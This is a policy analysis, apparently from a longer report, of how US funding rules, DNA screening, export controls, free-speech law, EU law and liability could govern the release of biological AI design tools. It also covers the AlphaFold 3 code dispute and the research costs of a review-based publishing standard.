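The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as research "with a biological agent" that makes the agent more harmful in one of seven ways. Training a model doesn't involve a biological agent, so the policy permits it unless an entity of concern is involved.

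The test for an entity of concern covers research in a country of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by a listed institution or person. A project on a harmless enzyme model could therefore lose its federal funding because of where the work takes place, and an American team could post a hazardous model without breaking the policy.

The policy could still affect some models indirectly. A laboratory that wants funding for borderline experiments has to submit a risk mitigation plan, which can include cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology and advance notice to journals. If the laboratory trained a model on the results, the plan could restrict how it released the model. The policy also counts an "information hazard" among the consequences that make research dangerous, but only for research that involves an agent.

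Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop anything, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes it as an oversight body. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary page from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, says the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish. Dual-use policies still focus on physical laboratory work and give little help in judging what computational studies produce, as the National Academies noted when they organised their workshop in April 2025.

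The policy's machinery for enforcement would be useful to a publishing standard:

- Lead researchers state in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and a designated official at the institution certifies each application.
- An independent review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that say "no" each year.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.
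- One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution.
- Grant terms make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Whistleblowers can sue under this law, and a guilty institution can owe three times the government's loss.

OSTP has to review the policy at least every four years, and it could add a clause on tools sooner:

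> The recipient will record the risk level of any biological AI tool that this award supported before releasing any part of it, and will release the tool only in a form that the level allows.

Conditions on sharing already exist for other research products. Boston University's *Biological Research and Export Controls* (2025) describes a National Institutes of Health (NIH) policy that took effect in October 2025. The policy bars researchers from sending human tissue and other samples from US persons to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Venezuela if NIH money helped to collect, store or use the samples.

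### The DNA screening policy as a pattern

The White House's policy of 5 November 2026 on DNA orders is a better model for a publishing condition, because it concerns a product that passes from one party to another. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federal grantees must buy DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The penalties are the same as in the July policy, including the link to the False Claims Act.

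The 2024 version of the US rules on synthetic DNA relied on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. Under the new version, NIST will write the standards and test suppliers and their software by trying to get past the screening. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

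For biological AI tools, a similar policy could require grant recipients to release level 3 and 4 tools only through certified hosts. NIST or another body would test a host's checks on users, for instance by applying for access under false identities. The host would keep records and report suspicious use. A university group would have to choose a certified host instead of designing its own checks.

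The comparison has limits. A DNA supplier that loses its certification can no longer sell to federally funded laboratories, and its past sales matter less each year as customers use up the DNA. But if a host wrongly releases a full model, copies can circulate forever. Certification would therefore protect hosted tools much better than distributed ones. NIST also has lists of dangerous sequences for testing screening software, whereas nobody has agreed on the boundaries between risk levels for biological algorithms.

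The screening policy also shows the limits of funding conditions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers, as 王 reports, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only within the United States and only to new machines, not to the many already in laboratories. NTI adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration can revise the policy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but NIST's part depends on money that Congress may not provide, and a publishing condition would add to NIST's work.

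### Export controls

US export rules cover software and technical information as well as goods, and violators can be imprisoned. But the Export Administration Regulations, which the Department of Commerce enforces, do not apply to most software or technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing, as does submitting a manuscript to a journal. The regulations also exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

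The exemptions perversely favour open release over the restricted release that the standard requires for level 3 models. A developer who puts code and weights online for everyone is outside the regulations, while one who follows the standard by giving a level 3 model only to approved users, and forbidding them to share it, remains subject to them because the model does not count as published. Most such models would need no licence for most countries, because nothing on the control list describes them, but the developer would still have to check for embargoed countries, sanctioned users and weapons-related uses.

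The Commerce Department tried to control weights directly in January 2025, with a rule on the most advanced AI models. The rule covered only closed weights, and its threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a thousand times the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that the administration kept other controls from January 2025, on high-end laboratory instruments. These controls are partly meant to keep rival countries from producing the datasets that the instruments make possible.

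Commerce could narrow the exemption for published software, as it has done for guns. Its rules still cover files that a 3D printer or milling machine can turn directly into a firearm, even if someone posts them online. Model weights resemble those files in that a person can run them without understanding them. But a design tool produces only a design, which someone still has to make and test.

In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that, under the EU regulation on dual-use exports, he needed an export licence before sending the H5N1 paper to *Science* in Washington. His team applied under protest and received the licence, and its institution, Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, went to court over whether one had been required.

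In September 2013, a Dutch district court ruled that publishing the paper required a licence. The EU regulation exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the court interpreted both exemptions narrowly. It found that the research had a practical aim and that the paper went beyond methods already public. In July 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such a paper.

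A European developer therefore can't be sure that planning to publish removes the need for a licence. But the case concerned a listed virus and instructions for changing it, and few biological AI tools are so closely tied to a listed agent. The pathogen model in NTI's level 4 example might be. Some of its outputs might also count as controlled technology, even if the model itself does not.

### Limits from free speech

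In the United States, a law that made developers ask permission before publishing would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional.

The main precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated posting encryption software online as an export and required a licence for it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel found that the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline in some cases, and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The full court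 then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place. The opinion is therefore influential but not binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules at issue were lawful, and it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

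Other courts have allowed restrictions on code for that reason. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a magazine's website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally.

No US appeals court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The government would have a better argument for restricting weights than it had for restricting encryption code, because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Developers could answer that scientists publish weights so that others can examine and test a model, which is an ordinary part of scientific debate. A standard that restricts weights but not papers or most code would be easier to defend in court than one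 that restricts all three.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that US law classifies certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, and that biology has no equivalent. Even the nuclear law proved awkward to enforce. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

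The government has more freedom when it sets conditions on funding, since nobody has to take the money, but courts still limit those conditions. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district court struck down a term in a contract for artificial heart research that required the researchers to get official approval before publishing preliminary findings. The judge found the term too vague and too restrictive. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use a grant to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. The clause on tools proposed above therefore covers only tools "that this award supported".

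These cases suggest how to write a rule that might survive a legal challenge. It would define the restricted tools by measurable capabilities, which would leave officials little discretion. For most tools, the developer would only have to test the tool and record the result. For an open release at level 4, the rule could require the developer to give the government 30 days' notice, and the government would have to persuade a judge to stop the release. If the government did nothing in that time, the developer could go ahead. Developers could still challenge such a law, and the result would be uncertain.

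### US statutes and pending bills

A statute could bind developers regardless of how they are funded. The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme for select agents. In June 2026, the president created a process for government review of advanced AI models before release, but it is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity.

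Some states have gone further. California's law of September 2025 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. But the law applies only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's law uses the same computing threshold. Specialised tools for biological design are trained with far less computation, so the laws don't cover them, even though they mention biological weapons prominently.

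This was predictable. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argued that proposals written for large language models would fit design tools poorly.

The state laws may not last, either. In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal law that would override many state AI laws and prevent states from penalising developers for what third parties do with their models. The proposal contains no biological safeguards. The Senate rejected a similar idea in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on new state AI laws from a budget bill.

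Several pending bills concern AI and biology, according to the Congressional Research Service and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. One of the newest, H.R. 10197, has been with a House committee since it was introduced on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). An older one, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), came out of a Senate committee in September 2025.

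| Bill | Main purpose | Likely effect on releasing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Mandatory screening by all DNA suppliers, under Department of Commerce rules | None directly; would make designs harder to produce |
| H.R. 10197 | Security of DNA synthesis | The same |
| S. 3952, Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | AI standards and evaluation tools, with a study of safeguards against biological and other misuse | Could supply tests for a standard |
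| S. 4363, Engineering Biology Readiness Act | A federal analysis of the risks of engineering biology, with recommendations | Could lead to later rules |
| S. 2676 and H.R. 7801, on cloud laboratories | A national network of remotely operated laboratories, with identity checks | None directly; would control one way to make designs |
| S. 854, Risky Research Review Act | A Life Sciences Research Security Board | Probably little; aimed at federal research funding |
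| S. 4069, AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Biological datasets that are easier to use with AI | None; would help developers train more tools |

None of these bills would set rules for publishing a biological AI tool. The AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, introduced in the previous Congress, came closer. It would have required the government to assess possible safeguards, including how developers release their models, but no committee voted on it.

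DNA screening has much more support. In June 2026, AI companies, biotechnology firms and scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties in the letter would fall on DNA suppliers, not on the makers of AI models or design tools. An AI company therefore gives up little by signing. Screening would still protect people from harmful designs made with any tool, including tools that no publishing rule covers.

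Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants members to merge the Senate and House screening bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

A publishing standard would need a statute, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend one. They want Congress to mandate binding national standards for access to biological AI tools, and federal agencies to set mandatory rules for releasing a model's weights and training code and for letting users fine-tune it. Developers of the most advanced design tools would have to document a dual-use risk assessment before releasing weights. The rules would also cover models below the computing thresholds for general-purpose AI that have advanced biological capabilities or were trained on biological data, which would close the gap in the state laws. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say little about how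 such rules would survive a First Amendment challenge.

### European law

The EU AI Act has large penalties and applies to companies anywhere that offer their AI in the European market. It doesn't regulate biological AI models as a category, so it covers such a tool only if one of its general rules applies.

Many biological tools fall under none of the EU AI Act's rules. The Act exempts AI that people develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A protein model that a university releases for other scientists would normally qualify for this exemption, but a tool that a company also sells for making commercial products might not. A biological tool inside a medical device could count as high-risk AI, which carries extensive testing and documentation duties, but those rules are meant to protect patients and would not prevent someone from misusing the underlying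 model.

The remaining route is through the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 exceeds the training threshold, but it doesn't meet the second criterion because it generates DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think regulators could interpret the definition more broadly, to include models that can do many different biological tasks. The developer would then have to document the model and describe its training data, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Adversarial testing and risk assessment are required only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations.

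The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act is better targeted at biological models. It would create a biosecurity advisory group to monitor biological AI models throughout their existence. If the group suspected that a model posed "biological systemic risk", it could alert the EU institutions and refer the case to the regulators who enforce the AI Act. The proposal is still a draft, and it would not require developers to wait before publishing a model, so an alert might come after thousands of people had downloaded it.

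### Liability

Liability does not require a regulator. If someone used a tool to cause harm, the victims could sue its developer, and the threat of lawsuits could make developers careful. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two main versions. Under negligence, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, as people who keep wild animals must when the animals do damage.

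A publishing standard would help courts decide negligence cases, which turn on whether a developer took reasonable care. A developer who had followed the standard could use the records kept under it as evidence of care, which would be harder to show for someone who had posted a level 4 tool openly. Courts could use a standard this way even if no legislature had adopted it.

But victims would first have to prove that the tool contributed to the harm. Investigators may never find out who made a pathogen, let alone which software they used. The developer would also argue that a criminal's deliberate act was the real cause. And a pandemic could cost trillions, which no university or start-up could pay. A company with $5 million in assets can lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $50 million one, so liability gives it no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Sherwood-Randall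 and colleagues conclude that liability should be a backstop to safety requirements that apply before release.

Protection from liability may be a more useful reward. SecureBio proposes that the government require independent biological evaluations for any AI model it buys or uses, and offer legal protection to developers who submit their models for testing and fix any problems found. A law could offer the same protection to developers of biological tools who follow the standard. The protection should not cover developers who hid what they knew, or they could use a favourable test result to avoid liability.

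### Three developers

Suppose three groups have each built the same level 4 tool, and each wants to post the weights for anyone to download.

The first is a federally funded laboratory at an American university. Today, it could go ahead unless the university had a stricter policy. Under the proposed funding condition, it would have to record the tool's level first, and open release would be a violation. The university's research office would probably step in long before any federal agency did, because the whole institution could lose its grants over one group's mistake. The lab could still try to pay for the work with a charitable donation. To address a similar problem, the July policy requires institutions to report dangerous experiments to their main federal funder even when the money comes from elsewhere, and the standard could include the same requirement. Forbidding the release of a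 privately funded tool would be much harder to defend after the Supreme Court's 2013 decision.

The second is an American start-up with private investors, no federal grants and no interest in journals, so funding conditions and journal editors can't constrain it. Export rules stop applying to the weights once it publishes them, and the California law doesn't cover it because it is small. A hosting site could refuse the files, but the company could post them on its own website. For now, the best pressure would come from organizations it wants something from. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the government make contracts, research partnerships and credits for cloud computing conditional on biosecurity requirements. Drug companies could also ask for a risk record before they buy, and investors or insurers could ask for one before they commit money. A start-up that needs none of these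 will be free to ignore the standard until Congress passes a statute.

The third group works in a country that has no such rule, and an American statute could not bind the group there. International journals and conferences could reject its paper, and foreign funders could refuse to support it. GitHub and Hugging Face could decline to host the tool, but the group could use a local site instead.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that American DNA screening rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The same pressure would apply to a foreign company that sells access to a hosted tool. But a foreign group that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and people in the United States could download the weights as easily as anyone else. If that happened, the government would have to treat the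 tool as public, warn DNA suppliers about what it can design, and reconsider whether the first two groups' versions still need restrictions.

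## What the standard would cost legitimate research

Most developers affected by a publishing standard would have harmless tools. The standard could make their results harder to reproduce, delay their work, cost them money, shut out scientists at poorer institutions, and discourage some people from starting a project. These problems need separate remedies. For example, free hosting wouldn't help a student whose thesis is waiting for a review panel's decision. A faster panel would, but it wouldn't help readers who can't test a restricted model.

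### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, which describes the algorithms but doesn't run, and a web server for non-commercial use that allowed ten predictions a day. The server accepted only certain small molecules, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could handle new drug-like molecules.

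In a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that nobody could test that claim. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group expected that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. Scientists would also lose the chance to build on the model, as other groups had built on AlphaFold 2 by adapting its open code for protein design.

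*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told critics in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code. She said that biosecurity is one of the factors it considers, and that it then works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode for the reviewers. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists, points out that DeepMind had never given biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes *Nature*'s news report, the company wanted to balance access for researchers against its commercial interests. A DeepMind spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to look for drugs.

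After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers promised to release AlphaFold 3, including the weights, for academic use within six months. The letter later passed 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and they had to request them. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list that approval took two to three days.

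A publishing standard would probably not have supported the original decision to withhold AlphaFold 3's code. AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the interaction predictor that NTI uses as its example of a level 1 tool. If *Nature* had asked for a recorded risk level, its editors could have seen whether there was a security reason to withhold the code or only a commercial one. Companies are entitled to trade secrets, but they should not be able to present them as a safety measure.

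The dispute also suggests that to check a model that really is dangerous, reviewers would need to run it on examples they choose, which pseudocode doesn't allow. Hosted access can be enough for many readers if the usage limits are generous, but at ten predictions a day, a test on 500 proteins would take 50 days. The host also has to keep old versions running so that people can repeat published results.

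Some checks require more than hosted access. For instance, someone has to know what was in a model's training data to check whether it included the test examples. For the most hazardous tools, an independent laboratory could do such checks in confidence and publish its conclusions, though readers would have to trust the laboratory.

### Money, staff and careers

Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that had introduced managed access or were considering it. Mainly the smaller organisations worried about the money and staff time it required.

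| Organisation | Costs and difficulties |
|---|---|
| Small organisation that studied synthesis screening | Staff time for each applicant; possible legal fees for user agreements and export rules |
| Small foundation that shares biological datasets | Legal fees and a lot of time spent on licences; hosting fees; administration; worries about liability |
| US national laboratory with biodefence tools | None with money or staff; a strong culture of openness among scientists |
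| International vaccine collaboration | Rules that have to work in many countries; export controls; liability |
| Funder and developer of biological models | Writing its own licences and training materials because it found little guidance |
| US national laboratory with an epidemic model | Very few journals willing to publish the results; heavy computing needs |

Carter and Butchello give no cost figures, so a funder would struggle to budget for managed access from this evidence. The foundation restricts its datasets mainly to let contributors publish first rather than for biosecurity, so some of these costs come with any kind of access control.

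Following the standard could put any developer, rich or poor, in conflict with journals. Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a developer of a level 4 tool who follows the standard could break a journal's rules unless journals accept managed access as a way of sharing. Several of the people interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what to release and what to restrict.

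Hosting costs also continue after a grant ends. Carter and Butchello expect that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover would struggle to keep up even the simple checks for level 2 tools. The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) quotes Jaime Yassif of NTI as saying that managed access would "cost a lot of money", which she said independent academics and small start-ups don't have. Yassif wanted governments to help pay.

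The standard would therefore disadvantage poorer institutions, whose scientists have more trouble passing checks on users and whose developers have no lawyers to write a licence or staff to vet applicants. If nobody else pays for those lawyers and staff, work on the riskier tools, including some of the most useful for vaccine research, will concentrate in wealthy companies and government laboratories.

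Following the standard could also hurt researchers' careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* was written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees. In this one member's judgement, the committees took years to recognise the value of open-source software, and most still wouldn't see a managed release as a comparable contribution. A young researcher who followed the standard would do more work than a rival who posted the weights on Hugging Face, and might get less credit for it.

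### What earlier biosecurity rules did to research

After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US tightened its controls on select agents. A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues compared how many papers scientists published per $1 million of funding before and after 2002. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that the number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover.

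The cost of a paper therefore rose about 5.7 times for anthrax, 2.3 times for Ebola and 1.5 times for the unregulated bacterium. Relative to the unregulated bacterium, it rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, notes that the study didn't account for the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew rapidly after 2001, and the total number of papers went up.

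Researchers blamed the rules for some of the inefficiency. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant describes interviews in which some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took and research money was going on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, waited about a month for access to its most secure area in 1998. By 2010, a new colleague needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-security laboratory for training.

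Most of this doesn't transfer to software. A model doesn't require physical barriers, high-security animal rooms or records of how much material is in each test tube. The select-agent rules also apply as soon as a laboratory has the organism, whereas a publishing standard would restrict only the release of a tool. The fivefold increase for anthrax is therefore a poor forecast for biological AI.

The 2012 and 2014 US policies on dual-use research are a closer comparison, because they consisted mainly of reviews. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers and safety staff about them for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. Most institutions spent little on compliance apart from staff time. But once a university decided a project was of concern, agreeing on a plan with the government could take up to five months. A design tool delayed that long could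 be nearly obsolete on release, given how quickly Boltz-1 followed AlphaFold 3.

The policies also led some people to avoid the work. At one university, 5 of 10 researchers who used small amounts of botulinum toxin withdrew from the programme that tracked such work, and at another, 9 of 10 did. They had used the toxin as a laboratory tool, and they either found a substitute or changed their research. Safety staff thought so many left because they weren't used to biosecurity rules. Berger and colleagues also report that many scientists shut down their research on the SARS virus when the government made the virus a select agent in 2012, seven years before a related virus caused COVID-19.

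Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and don't claim that their examples are typical. Still, many developers of biological AI are in much the same position as the toxin users. A machine-learning group that includes viral proteins for variety could avoid a review by leaving them out, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3 for safety reasons. Leaving them out would hinder virus research somewhat, and nobody would record that as an effect of the standard.

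Vague wording makes the problem worse. In 2017, the select-agent programme required laboratories to prove that their methods for killing dangerous organisms worked. In its guidance, the programme encouraged them to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible". Some university committees responded by setting extremely strict requirements or hesitating to approve anything. Almost a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method.

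In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Many worried, however, that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers.

### How many harmless tools a review would hold up

Suppose developers release 1,000 tools a year and 20 of them are of real concern. That is roughly the share that the Global Risk Index rated Red or Amber, although its team assessed few tools closely. Suppose also that a review catches 90% of the tools of concern and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

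Suppose reviewers screen 1,000 tools, 20 of which are of concern, and they flag 90% of the tools of concern and 5% of the harmless ones. They would stop 18 tools of concern, miss 2, and hold up 49 harmless ones. They would be right about 95% of the time, yet almost three-quarters of the tools they flag would be harmless, because there are so many more harmless tools.

There are two obvious ways to reduce this number. The first is a narrower scope, covering only tools that might have a capability on a short list. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tools qualify, including 19 of the 20 tools of concern. The second is a quick first check of every tool, such as a one-page form. Suppose this check sends 95% of the tools of concern and 10% of the others to full review. The table rounds the results to whole tools.

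| Illustrative design | Full reviews | Tools of concern stopped | Tools of concern missed | Harmless tools held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Narrower scope | 200 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| Quick first check | 117 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 36 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Either change spares at least four-fifths of the harmless tools but lets one more tool of concern through. That isn't obviously a good trade when the missed tool may stay online forever. But reviewers with 117 cases instead of 1,000 could study each one much more carefully. If that raised their detection rate from 90% to 95%, the design with the quick first check would stop 18 tools again.

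The table optimistically assumes that mistakes in the first check and the full review are independent. Both might flag a harmless tool trained on many viral sequences. In the worst case, all 49 harmless tools would also fail the first check, and the reviewers would still hold them all up. The first check would then save time for everyone else but not help those 49.

A first check of many thousands of papers is feasible. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints for dual-use research in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, using a word filter followed by a language model. Such a system checks only the paper, so it could miss an ability of the algorithm that the developers didn't describe.

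### Protections for researchers

A standard could limit these costs with rules like the following. The time limits are suggestions.

- Developers may release a tool openly unless it has a capability on the standard's list. Anyone who wants to restrict it has to name the capability and give the evidence.
- The list is short, and institutions may not add to it in the standard's name. The policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and seven types of experiment, but some universities reviewed research more broadly.
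- The first check takes at most five working days and a full review at most 30 days.
- Developers receive written reasons for a restriction, and an independent appeal takes at most another 30 days.
- A journal's reviewers get confidential access to the working model, and the journal accepts managed access as meeting its rules on sharing code and data.
- Funders pay for hosting if the developer follows the standard. Carter and Butchello recommend free or cheap computing for this purpose.
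- Developers who keep an honest record face no penalty for misjudging a tool's risk level. Funders and universities count a managed release as a research output.
- Restrictions on individual tools expire after two years unless renewed, like those in the annex. The developer can ask for an earlier decision if a comparable tool becomes openly available.

The deadlines are the hardest part to get right. If a developer could release a tool openly whenever the panel was late, a dangerous tool might go online because the panel was busy. But if the developer had to wait for a decision however long it took, the panel would have little reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise would let the developer offer hosted access after 30 days, with level 4 checks on users, while the panel finishes its work. The developer could withdraw that access if it proved to be a mistake.

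Meeting deadlines also requires paid staff. If five people each spent a day on every one of the 117 full reviews in the example, the reviews would take 585 working days a year, or between two and three full-time jobs. These jobs would cost little for a government, but somebody has to fund them before the standard takes effect.

### Whether openness should be the default

The National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025) reports that Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan questioned whether total openness should always be the default in science. He agreed that openness had brought great benefits. But dangerous work in biology has become cheaper and accessible to many more people, so the balance of risks and benefits may have changed. Scientists already control access to data about human subjects, which suggests they could accept similar controls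 elsewhere. Imperiale didn't claim to know how such a system would work.

Anthony Gitter, one of the scientists who wrote the AlphaFold 3 letter, took nearly the opposite position at the same workshop. Gitter wanted "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs, and credited openness with much of the rapid progress in biological AI. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative warned against putting too many obstacles in the way of legitimate research, and added that strict controls in one country might drive computational work abroad because it is easy to move.

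The two sides may be closer than they sound. Imperiale later co-wrote *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), which proposes Biosecurity Data Levels that would leave the vast majority of biological data open. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework and that its purpose isn't to slow science. Gitter accepts that some research may be too harmful to do at all.

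They differ mainly over what should happen to a tool that nobody has assessed yet. Its developer can post it immediately if openness is the default, but otherwise has to wait. A compulsory first check would address much of Imperiale's concern but delay release by a few days. The presumption of openness could then apply to every tool that passes.

The right default also depends on how many tools are dangerous. In the example, only 20 in 1,000 were of concern, so a long wait for everyone would mostly delay harmless work. If better models and AI agents raised that number to 200, the same review would stop 180 tools of concern and hold up 40 harmless ones. More than four-fifths of the flagged tools would be of concern, which would make Imperiale's position much easier to defend.
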